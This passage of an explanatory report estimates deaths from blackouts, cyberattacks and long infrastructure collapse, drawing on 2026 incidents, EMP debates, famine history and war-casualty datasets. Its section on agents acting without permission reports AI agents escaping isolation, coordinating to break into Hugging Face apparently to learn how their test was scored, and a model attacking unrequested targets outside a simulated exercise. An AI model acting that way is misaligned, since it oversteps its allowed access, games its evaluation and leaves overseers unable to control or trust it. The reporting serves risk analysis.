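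This argument is persuasive for peacetime but less so during a war, when a state may already be suffering the retaliation it feared. Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. France took four weeks to accuse Iran publicly of an attack on its supermarkets in October 2026, and Iran denies responsibility.

GovAI suggests that a $10 billion attack might be a more useful threshold. Attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier, so AI models would probably become able to help with them sooner, and an earlier warning would be more useful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also criticizes existing thresholds, arguing that those of AI companies typically have little grounding in a specific threat and that those of governments are vague. It proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one step, such as a model's score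 on a hacking test, changes the estimates for the others.

A blackout that caused $10 billion in damage would still be enormous. If damage rises in proportion to person-days without power, it would take 70 million person-days, such as 10 million people without power for a week. But a dollar threshold is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because a cyberattack can cause that much damage without a blackout. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage and brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*.

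Estimates of blackout costs also vary widely. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that a four-day blackout affecting 93 million people across 15 American states would cause $243 billion in damage, or $1 trillion in a more severe version, according to Fortune (2015). If everyone lost power for all four days, even the lower figure is about $650 per person-day, compared with about $140 in GovAI's scenario.

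The table estimates deaths using two rates per million person-days. The lower rate is 9 deaths, as before, and the higher is 30, the top of the range for Texas in 2021.

| Blackout | Million person-days | Deaths at 9 per million | Deaths at 30 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015, if all lost power for six hours | 0.06 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 2 |
| $10 billion attack, scaled down from GovAI's scenario | 70 | 630 | 2,100 |
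| Lloyd's scenario, 93 million people for four days | 372 | About 3,300 | About 11,200 |
| $100 billion attack in GovAI's scenario | 700 | 6,300 | 21,000 |

At either rate, the $100 billion attack would kill enough people to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, although its cost would be below the framework's "hundreds of billions". The rate would have to reach about 143 deaths per million person-days for 100,000 people to die in that week. No recorded blackout has come close to that rate, but extreme heat or the loss of running water across a whole region might push it that high.

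### The attacks of 2026

On 19 August 2026, US agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI warned of an "active threat" to programmable logic controllers made by Siemens. These are small industrial computers that control pumps and other machinery in waterworks, power plants and factories. According to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026), the agencies believed that AI was dramatically reducing the time and expertise the hackers needed. But Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, describes the hackers' activity as reconnaissance and tool development, which prepare for an attack but do no damage themselves.

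The August warning followed at least 30 cyber incidents that hit water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Security experts suspected Iran, but federal officials had not formally blamed it, and President Trump said he did not think Iran was involved. The warning is not proof that AI caused the incidents.

Small utilities are poorly equipped to respond to such warnings. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs a security company, describes a water utility with one IT worker who looks after everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. Watters has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description is plausible. If AI lets attackers work through hundreds of such utilities with little extra effort, their small size will protect them less than it used to.

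France suffered clearer physical damage. On the night of 11 October, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators and freezers at about 700 sites, most of them supermarkets. Some units overheated and caught fire, and French officials counted at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The attack also spoiled food worth millions of euros, and the same hackers moderately disrupted several small hydroelectric plants. On 9 November, France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran called the accusations "baseless" the next day, KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports.

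A second wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites run by France's national blood service, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). The French report that accused Iran did not cover this wave. *Could Iran-linked cyberattacks reach Europe's homes and critical infrastructure?* (Arab News) explains that the blood survived because staff watch it in person around the clock and could move it to other refrigerators. News coverage of the two waves mentions no deaths.

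Nobody has confirmed that the French attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it. France's cybersecurity agency ruled out a sophisticated attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. Experts in N1's *Koliko je ranjiva opskrba hranom*, a Croatian news report, thought that advanced AI was not involved. However, the security company Claroty told reporters that AI had helped it reproduce known flaws in refrigeration equipment made by Danfoss, one of the affected brands, in 28 minutes for six dollars. AI may soon make it easy for almost anyone to carry out attacks that skilled hackers already find easy.

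The French attack reached more sites in one night than GovAI's scenario might require, but the sites were much easier to attack. Many had similar, poorly protected equipment, so the hackers needed little of the varied expertise a grid attack would take. Shops can also recover quickly. One supermarket manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day and threw away €3,000 of food, though he expected restocking to take nearly a week, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

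An earlier attack in Poland supports GovAI's view that reaching many energy sites is not enough. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit 30 renewable energy sites and a large plant that produces heat and electricity, according to *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. They disrupted communication between the renewable sites and the grid operator, but the sites kept generating electricity. The attackers also failed to cut off anyone's heat (CERT Polska, 2026). CERT Polska still called the attacks a significant escalation because they affected industrial equipment as well as office computers.

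### When AI fails inside a system

According to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, grid operators use AI to forecast demand minutes to days ahead, sometimes for a single neighbourhood or building. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) also describes AI tools for controlling the grid in real time, supporting operators' decisions and predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

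One bad forecast in one control room should do little harm, because operators keep power stations in reserve for such errors. A fault that hit many companies at once, because they all relied on the same model or supplier, would be much more dangerous.

An outage on 19 July 2024 showed how far such a failure can spread, although AI did not cause it. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres relied on many of them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

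CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. There were too few technicians for millions of machines, so some organisations took days to recover. The outage hit so many organisations at once because they had all installed the same program.

A wrong answer from an AI tool could be harder to notice than a crashed computer. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of the risks that AI brings to critical infrastructure, gives a hypothetical example. A company that runs high-voltage lines uses an AI assistant to help staff diagnose faults and decide what to switch on or off. During an emergency, the assistant relies on information that an attacker has corrupted and recommends a dangerous but plausible action, which an operator who is short of time accepts.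 This puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid, and other automated tools reuse the corrupted information, which delays the recovery.

Thapa and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, but an ordinary error in a manual or database could have the same effect as the attack in their example.

Suppose a storm cuts power to 10 million people, and bad advice from an AI tool extends the average outage from two days to three. The delay adds 10 million person-days without power, or about 90 deaths at 9 deaths per million person-days. If utilities serving 100 million people had all lost power and relied on the same tool, the same delay would add about 900 deaths.

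The largest malfunctions would probably be widespread but fairly short. Johansmeyer points out that engineers can usually undo the damage from a cyberattack, and the same is true of most software faults. A malfunction could last much longer if it led operators to overload equipment that takes months to replace, or if it disabled the tools and telephone networks they need to restart the grid.

### Agents acting without permission

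In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

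The breach caused no known physical damage or deaths, but it weakens two of GovAI's reasons for reassurance. GovAI considers coordination the main limit on a very large attack, and hundreds of agents coordinated this breach without a human organiser. They attacked only one company's computers, which is far easier than disabling hundreds of different pieces of grid equipment. Coordination therefore remains a limit, but it may depend less on how many skilled people an attacker can recruit.

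The other reason is deterrence. Fear of retaliation can keep a government from attacking, but no government or person decided to attack Hugging Face. Threats of retaliation can make AI companies more careful, but they are unlikely to stop an agent already doing something its developer did not foresee.

AISI has seen unauthorised attacks in simulations too. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's model Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on simulated targets outside the limits of the exercise, compared with 6.3 per cent for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some safeguards were off, the test is a poor guide to how often the public version would do this, but the difference between the models suggests the problem can grow as models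 become more capable.

An agent can only black out a city if it has, or gains, access to the equipment that controls the power. Such a failure would be widespread if many utilities gave similar access to copies of the same model, because the copies would share its faults. It would last longer if nobody realised which agents were responsible. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Operators might also hesitate to switch off agents that had taken over essential work.

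### Can AI defence and faster repair make up for this?

AI can also help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered $100 million in credits so that more than 150 companies and the US government could test Mythos and use it to find weaknesses in their own software, according to CSIS. The US Department of Energy expects AI to help predict flood damage, identify worn-out power lines and coordinate faster disaster recovery, according to E&E News' *DOE outlines how AI will shape the grid*. If faster repairs cut the average wait for power by a tenth, they would prevent about a tenth of the deaths, assuming a constant death rate per person-day without power.

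Researchers disagree about whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI might change each one. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, but attackers choose when and where to strike and may need only one success. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer because AI will strengthen some advantages and weaken others.

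*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives an economic reason to expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. The most powerful AI is increasingly expensive to run. A defender may be unable to afford to run it on every system that needs protection, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target.

How quickly infrastructure owners can fix a weakness probably matters more than how quickly AI can find it. According to KJZZ, industrial machines are often old, and operators are reluctant to stop a water pump or a hospital's cooling system to update its software. Danfoss had fixed a flaw that Claroty found in its products in 2025. But Danfoss said that most of the devices hackers took over in October 2026 were obsolete models that no longer received updates. The shops would still have needed new equipment even if AI had found every flaw in those devices.

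Recovery from a national attack would also depend on who is in charge, which better AI would do little to settle. CSIS points out that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates the civilian response but has no clear power to direct other parts of the government. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre where the agencies could work side by side, partly because the attack might disrupt their communications.

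The strongest objection to relying on AI is that people may lose the ability to work without it. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews went to substations and operated switches by hand, which helped restore power within hours. France's blood service saved its stock because people were in the building. A utility that gives such work to AI will probably employ fewer people who can do it, and those who remain will get less practice, but this loss of skill may go unnoticed until the AI fails.

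As a rough calculation, suppose that AI shortens 99 out of every 100 blackouts by 10 per cent, but the hundredth lasts longer because the AI has failed and too few people can do its work. If all the blackouts would otherwise have been the same size, AI still reduces the total person-days without power unless the hundredth lasts about eleven times as long as it would have without AI (eleven days instead of one, for example). If the death rate rose during the longer outage, a shorter extension would be enough to cancel out the deaths prevented in the other 99.

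AI is likely to save lives in ordinary blackouts. In the rare ones that could kill tens of thousands of people, much depends on whether utilities keep enough trained staff and simple controls to operate without AI. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system is allowed to do, isolating it from other systems, keeping a way to undo its actions and requiring human approval for important ones. Human approval is the weakest of these protections, since the operator in their example approved the dangerous action.

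## How many would die if a country lost its infrastructure for months?

No large country has lost power, water and transport nationwide for months, so nobody has measured how many people would die. The best-known estimate is that two-thirds to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year. With a population of about 340 million, that is roughly 230 to 310 million deaths, more than ten thousand times the 21,000 deaths at the top of the range for GovAI's $100 billion attack scenario. The estimate didn't come from a model, but the best argument for it is worth taking seriously.

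### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

The figure comes from debates about electromagnetic pulse, or EMP, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground. An EMP could damage electronics across much of a continent without directly hurting anyone below. The estimate is about the long blackout that would follow, so it is relevant here even though the cause is a nuclear explosion rather than an AI-related failure. William Graham, the physicist who chaired a congressional commission on EMP, told Congress that a widespread cyberattack could also be catastrophic.

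The lower figure, two-thirds, comes from a question Congressman Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland asked at a House hearing in July 2004. He suggested that the population might shrink by two-thirds if American technology went back a century. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, replied that the late nineteenth-century population had been smaller by almost a factor of ten. In March 2005, Wood told a Senate subcommittee that an EMP attack "might cause the deaths of 90 percent" of Americans. At the same hearing, he attributed a much lower estimate to the commission, of tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for over a year. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, an article by Graham and two other advocates of protecting the grid, James Woolsey and Peter Pry, quotes these exchanges.

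In July 2008, Bartlett told another House hearing that he had read a prepublication copy of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack leaves 90 per cent of Americans dead after a year and only 25,000 people alive in New York City. He asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range" (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). He cited no model in his answer. He said that the country had no experience of such a loss, but that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people.

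Other witnesses repeated the figure. Pry (2015), in *The EMP Threat*, told a House hearing that a long blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee two months later that there were two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds and 90 per cent, and that the commission's 2008 report covered them briefly. But the passages that he, Graham and Pry later quoted from that report contain no percentage, only a warning that "many people may ultimately die".

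A 2019 review, *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, found no published model behind the 90 per cent figure and could not validate a primary source for it. The review cited Pry's 2015 statement for the figure and the 2004 hearing as evidence that Graham had given no estimate of deaths. It missed the 2008 hearing, where Graham endorsed 90 per cent in a short answer to a question about a novel. The figure therefore has an official source, but the 2008 transcript gives no reason to doubt the review's finding that it has no published model behind it.

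Graham, Woolsey and Pry deny that the commission's warning came from the novel, and the dates support them. Wood gave the 90 per cent figure in 2005, four years before the novel came out, so the novelist may have taken it from the commission.

### Counting back to an earlier century

Graham and Wood both reasoned that a country without electricity could support only as many people as it did before it had electricity. The estimated death toll depends heavily on which year's population they use, as this calculation for today's 340 million Americans shows.

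| Year used for comparison | US population then | Share of today's population that would die |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 91% |
| 1882 | 50 million | 85% |
| 1922 | 110 million | 68% |

The populations for 1882 and 1922 come from The National Interest. Graham's figure of 30 million matches the population in about 1860, several decades before the period Wood mentioned.

The bigger problem is that all of these past populations were smaller than the land could have fed, so they are a poor guide to how many people could survive. The United States in 1860 was thinly settled and growing quickly. China fed about 400 million people in 1900 with almost no electricity, tractors or factory-made fertiliser, although most of them were farmers and famines were common.

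### The strongest case for a very high toll

A better argument is that people would die before they could adapt, however many the land could eventually support. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans live on farms, compared with nearly 40 per cent in 1900, and the horses and mules that once pulled the ploughs are gone. Wood warned in 2004 that if fuel and electricity were cut off for long enough, Americans would miss the harvest and starve the following winter.

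People would have little time to find other sources of food and water. According to the commission's 2008 report, people die after three or four days without water and after one or two months without food. After two weeks without food, the average person can do almost nothing. Graham agreed with Bartlett that a typical city has about three days' supply of food. Regional warehouses hold about 30 days' worth of perishable food, but most of it would spoil without refrigeration.

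Each failure would also delay repairs to the others, since fuel depots need electricity and tanker drivers need food and water. Graham added that if the failure spanned a continent, the help arriving from the edges of the affected area could be too little.

This case assumes that the grid stays down almost everywhere for about a year, which is uncertain. The 2019 review describes three studies of how an EMP would affect the grid. One found little damage, another found that the whole US grid would collapse, and the third, by a research institute funded by the electricity industry, found damage to only a few scattered transformers. A report for Lloyd's estimated that an extreme solar storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for up to one or two years. That would be a disaster, but most of the country could still send help.

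Some officials expected communications to recover quickly. Peter Fonash of the Department of Homeland Security told the Senate in 2005 that tests of the main telephone switches had found minimal lasting damage from EMP (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security*). Even Pry wrote that, with good planning, rapid recovery of the grid could prevent mass starvation. Both sides' arguments therefore depend heavily on how fast infrastructure recovers.

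Graham pointed out that the 2003 blackout in the north-east left the grid undamaged because its protective equipment worked, whereas an EMP would damage that equipment first. An AI-related failure would be more like his EMP scenario if it also disabled the protective equipment.

### Would there be enough food?

Even if a city has only three days' food, the United States as a whole has much more. A person can survive on about 0.6 kg of grain a day, so 340 million people would need about 75 million tonnes a year. American farmers usually harvest at least 350 million tonnes of maize alone, mostly for livestock, ethanol and export. Soon after the harvest, grain stores therefore hold enough calories to feed everyone for several years, though a diet of little but maize would eventually cause deficiency diseases. Stocks are much smaller in late summer.

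*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) also finds that large American food reserves would delay starvation, even if nobody could grow crops. But it assumes infrastructure is undamaged, so while it is good evidence that the food exists, it doesn't show that the food would reach people during a blackout.

Delivering the grain would take little fuel. The whole country would need about 200,000 tonnes a day, or 10,000 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. If each lorry made a round trip of 2,000 km and burned 35 litres of diesel per 100 km, they would use about 7 million litres a day. Americans normally use about a hundred times as much diesel. Trains would need even less. The harder tasks, which nobody has tried for a whole country, would be getting diesel out of storage tanks without mains power, finding drivers willing to leave their families, and telling them where to go.

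In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled the food supply's links to the grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. They tested the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. If recovery took a year, as it might after an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), widespread famine could follow.

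This is the best modelling evidence for a very high death toll from a long collapse, although a widespread famine could kill far fewer than 90 per cent of the population. The worst of the Venezuelan blackouts used to test the model lasted about a week, so the test cannot show whether the model correctly predicts what people would do in the sixth month.

### Water, rationing, aid and migration

Water is the most urgent problem. The EMP commission expected people whose taps ran dry to drink from lakes, streams and ponds, so disease would probably kill more of them than thirst. The risk also depends on geography. Almost all of New York City's water flows from upstate reservoirs by gravity, so lower floors could keep their supply for some time, while southern Arizona gets much of its water from a canal whose pumps lift it nearly 900 metres.

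Water and sewage systems use only a few per cent of American electricity, so even a grid running at a tenth of its capacity could supply most of them if the lines still reached them. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* finds that even with no industry at all, it would be technically possible to meet needs such as water and heating for nearly everyone in the short and medium term. However, frightened people without telephones might not organise this in time.

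Even if a country had enough food in total, whether everyone got enough would probably depend on rationing. Officials would have to stop farmers feeding grain to animals, reserve diesel for supplying food and water, and give free food to people who could not pay by card. *How catastrophes impact access to food*, by ALLFED, a research group that studies how to feed people after disasters, notes that famines often occur because those most in need cannot get food, for financial or political reasons. If richer people hoarded supplies, others could starve.

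Foreign aid could also be larger than Graham's argument suggests, if other countries still had power. Americans would need 75 million tonnes of grain in a year, which is about 15 per cent of what countries normally trade. Ships could bring it to the coasts, but ports would need power and fuel to unload it. Outside supplies helped keep people alive in Puerto Rico, though the United States has about a hundred times as many people.

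People could also move closer to food instead of waiting for deliveries. Many Puerto Ricans left for the mainland after Hurricane Maria, and migration would reduce how much food has to reach the largest cities. But towns might turn newcomers away, and crowded camps spread disease. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* finds that people could relocate even in a global collapse, using ships converted to sail, though this too is a calculation of what is possible, not a prediction.

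| What the 90 per cent claim assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Food runs out | Strong evidence against this for total calories, at least after a harvest |
| Fuel runs out | The need is small compared with normal use, but nobody has tested distribution without the grid |
| People cannot find safe water | Real outages show contamination and disease, but no large country has gone months without pumping |
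| Rationing fails | The model of Blouin and colleagues suggests that distribution matters greatly, but cannot predict what officials would do |
| Too little foreign aid arrives | Good evidence that aid helps on an island, but none for a continent |
| Too few people can move to food | People do leave after disasters, but only modelling covers a whole country |

The 90 per cent figure requires nearly all of these assumptions to hold for most of a year. It would mean about 2,500 deaths per million person-days, roughly 270 times the rate in Spain and Puerto Rico. If recovery takes a year and distribution breaks down, a death toll in the tens of millions is much more plausible, but that range is also a judgement and does not come from a tested model.

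### What would happen to the harvest?

Stored grain would eventually run out, so the number of deaths in a long collapse would also depend on what farmers could grow. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimated yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. Together, these crops supply 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet.

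They divided the world into grid cells about 9 km across and compared yields in cells with different amounts of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. Their model has the form

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here μ is the expected yield in a cell, each x is one influence, such as the nitrogen applied per hectare, and each β measures how strongly that influence affects the yield. As in the model of deaths in Spain and Portugal, each influence changes the expected value by a percentage. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the model to 80 per cent of the cells and tested it on the rest. They then replaced today's inputs with those farmers would have in each of two phases after a collapse.

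In the first phase, which lasts a year, farmers use up existing stocks. Farming needs the equivalent of about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and the world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, so tractors keep running if farmers get most of it. This partly answers Wood's fear of a missed harvest. But irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops, and fertiliser falls by nearly nine-tenths because only the previous year's surplus is left. The study assumes pesticides fall by a similar amount. People also slaughter most of their livestock for food, which leaves less manure.

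In the second phase, stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide are gone. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only nitrogen that farmers add to the soil.

| Crop | Yield loss in phase 1 | Yield loss in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do relatively well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Losses grow from about 30 to 48 per cent in North America and Oceania, and from about 25 to 44 per cent in Europe and South America. Africa loses only about 26 per cent on average because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs. The worst-affected areas could lose up to 75 per cent.

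These estimates may be too optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues left out modern seed varieties for lack of data, and they say this probably underestimates the losses. They also assume that some transport still works. The second phase needs one working animal for every five hectares, and although the United States has plenty of cattle, hardly any are trained to pull a plough.

Another weakness of the method is that it compares different places instead of following the same fields as they lose supplies. In the model, rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides. That is hard to believe, and suggests that some of the estimated effects of inputs are really due to other differences between regions.

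### Why lower yields do not translate directly into deaths

If crop yields fell by 48 per cent, the proportion of people who starved could be smaller. A large share of today's crops goes to animal feed and fuel, and people could eat much of that grain instead. If the American maize harvest fell from 350 million tonnes to about 180 million, it would still contain more than twice the calories that Americans need to survive.

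The world as a whole has less to spare. The four crops have recently yielded about 2.9 billion tonnes a year, counting rice after milling. The losses in phase 2 would reduce that to about 1.6 billion, but 8.2 billion people need roughly 1.8 billion tonnes of grain a year. Other crops could probably cover the gap, but only if people wasted little and shared food fairly evenly.

Farmers could also change their methods. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* models the loss of output without industry and concludes that methods that need no industry could feed everyone on earth several times over. That seems optimistic given the thin margin in the calculation above. Researchers connected with ALLFED produced much of this work, including the studies by Moersdorf and Blouin, so their results are not fully independent.

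Deaths could also be higher than estimates based on total harvests, because a yield model cannot capture the timing of food shortages or deaths from disease. People in a region may starve in spring even if a good harvest is due in autumn, and hungry people are more likely to die of infections.

### North Korea and Cuba

The Soviet Union supplied North Korea and Cuba on favourable terms until it collapsed in 1991. Both countries then lost much of the fuel and fertiliser that modern farming needs, but only North Korea had a mass famine.

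By 1993, North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen by about 90%. Its farms relied on electric pumps for irrigation and on local factories for fertiliser, and both faltered as energy ran short. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then destroyed crops and stored grain.

Estimates of the North Korean famine's death toll vary more than tenfold. The government acknowledged 220,000 deaths. In 2012, the demographers Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek estimated 240,000 to 420,000. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West had earlier estimated 600,000 to one million, and some aid groups gave figures of up to 3.5 million.

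| Estimate for North Korea | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 1995 to 1998 | 220,000 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | 1993 to 2000 | 240,000 to 420,000 |
| Goodkind and West | 1995 to 2000 | 600,000 to 1 million |
| Some aid groups | Mid to late 1990s | Up to 3.5 million |

The highest figures relied on interviews with refugees in China. Many of them came from the hard-hit north-east, so applying their losses to the whole country probably exaggerated the toll. The lowest of the demographers' estimates relied on official censuses, which outsiders could not fully check. A toll between 240,000 and one million seems most credible, or roughly 1 to 5 per cent of a population of about 21 million, over several years.

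Cuba also suffered badly when its oil imports roughly halved and its fertiliser imports fell by about three-quarters. Average food intake dropped by around a third, adults lost weight, and more than 50,000 people developed nerve damage linked to poor diet, which partly blinded some of them. Death rates rose among older people, but there was no mass starvation.

How food was distributed explains part of the difference. Cuba's ration book covered everyone and gave children and pregnant women extra food. North Korea's ration system favoured the capital, the army and officials, and deliveries to the north-east collapsed early. Cuba also broke up most of its state farms in 1993 and let farmers sell surplus food at markets the next year. North Korean officials cut the amount of grain farmers could keep, so many farmers hid part of the harvest.

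Cuba had natural and economic advantages as well. Its warm climate allows crops to grow all year, while North Korea is mountainous and has long, cold winters. Cuba kept importing food and received foreign currency from tourists and Cubans' relatives abroad. North Korea did not appeal widely for aid until 1995, and it cut its own food purchases when aid arrived. It also restricted travel, which made it harder for hungry people to look for food.

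The two countries differ in too many ways to tell which explanation matters most, but they show that losing fuel and fertiliser need not cause a famine when a government shares food reasonably fairly. They are imperfect guides to a sudden American collapse, since both lost supplies over several years and kept some electricity. Still, the highest estimate of deaths in North Korea is about a sixth of the population, far below 90 per cent, even though the government made the famine much worse.

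### National and global collapse

At its height, foreign food aid reached about a third of North Koreans. If only one country's infrastructure fails, it can hope for similar help, because factories elsewhere still make fertiliser, medicines and transformers, and ships can still deliver them. How much this helps depends on the country's size, since aid agencies have experience providing relief for 20 million people but not for 340 million.

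A national collapse could also kill people abroad. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that much of the world's trade in food and fertiliser depends on a few large countries, including the United States. If American exports stopped, poor countries that import their grain would face higher prices and shortages, even if their own power stayed on.

In a global collapse, no unaffected countries would be left to send help. Moersdorf and colleagues list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack on many countries' grids or industries, and a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 that kept essential workers at home. AI could most plausibly contribute through the cyberattack, but past attacks on grids have been far smaller than that. Countries also use different equipment and run their grids separately, which makes it harder for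 one failure to stop them all. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even when systems are connected, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures may keep a failure from spreading.

Countries would probably recover from a global collapse at different speeds. The first large industrial country to restart its factories and ports could send fertiliser and spare parts to the others. The number of deaths elsewhere would then depend partly on how soon that country recovered and how much its government chose to share.

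## How many people do non-nuclear wars kill?

Non-nuclear wars have killed between about a thousand and more than 70 million people, and published tolls for the same war can differ by a factor of ten. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different groups of people, but armies also hide their losses, and people who starve often die far from anyone who keeps records. A fair comparison with a blackout has to include indirect deaths, most of which the main datasets leave out.

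### What the main datasets count

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records an armed conflict when fighting that involves at least one government causes 25 or more battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a war if those deaths reach 1,000 in the year. *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines battle-related deaths as those directly linked to combat, including civilians who die in crossfire or bombing. UCDP counts deliberate attacks on civilians separately, as "one-sided violence", and does not count deaths from disease or hunger.

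The Correlates of War Project, an older American effort, also sets its threshold for a war at 1,000 battle deaths, but its latest version counts only troops, including those who died of disease, according to Stockholm University's codebook for a related dataset. The project's records go back to 1816, while Uppsala's cover the years since 1989 (Our World in Data, 2023). A third dataset, from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, covers soldiers and civilians killed in combat between 1946 and 2008.

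These measures can give very different death tolls for the same war. Suppose that fighting kills 20,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians, militias massacre another 15,000 civilians, disease kills 5,000 soldiers, and hunger and lack of medical care kill 100,000 civilians.

| Measure | Deaths in the invented war |
|---|---|
| Correlates of War battle deaths | 25,000 |
| Uppsala battle-related deaths | 30,000 |
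| All violent deaths | 45,000 |
| Excess deaths, direct and indirect | 150,000 |

No single multiplier converts battle deaths into total deaths. *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2005) compares the two for nine African wars, using estimates of total deaths. Battle deaths were less than 2 per cent of the total in Ethiopia between 1976 and 1991, but may have been as much as 29 per cent in Mozambique. The proportion is likely to be much higher when two well-supplied armies fight along a fixed front.

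In 2025, organised violence killed about 244,600 people worldwide, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). That includes about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence and 14,500 in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) used Uppsala's data and gave a total of more than 255,000. The 4 per cent gap is small compared with the uncertainty about individual wars.

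### Sudan in 2025

Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. The conflict monitor ACLED counted about 19,000 violent deaths in Sudan in 2025, while Uppsala counted more than 70,000. *Sudan's death toll in 2025 could be as high as 100,000* (Vesco, Deniz and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap to one city, El-Fasher, which the Rapid Support Forces captured in October after an 18-month siege. Yale researchers used survivors' reports and satellite images to estimate that at least 60,000 people were killed there by the end of the year.

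Uppsala's and ACLED's figures differ because the two organisations have different rules for deaths that nobody can date. Uppsala accepted Yale's estimate and entered it as a single "summary" event. ACLED normally counts only deaths it can link to a specific incident, and it uses the most conservative figure when sources disagree. It sometimes spreads a credible total across known incidents, but it describes its Sudanese figures as a minimum.

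Vesco and her team also tried to measure the uncertainty by surveying the experts who compile Uppsala's data and building a model that turns a single reported number into a range of plausible ones. For Sudan in 2025, the model gave a 90 per cent chance that the toll was between 73,000 and 90,000, with a most likely value near 80,000. This range is surprisingly narrow, and it depends on the judgement of the same people who produced the original count, so it would not reveal a serious error in Yale's estimate. The team acknowledges that it cannot check the result against the true number.

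Household interviews and social networks can uncover deaths that news reports miss. *War time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab et al.) estimated 26,024 violent deaths in Khartoum State in the first 14 months of the war (interval 12,571 to 58,704), while ACLED's count for the whole country over the same period was 20,178. The paper also estimated 61,202 deaths from all causes in Khartoum, but this is not a count of excess deaths because some of those people would have died in peacetime.

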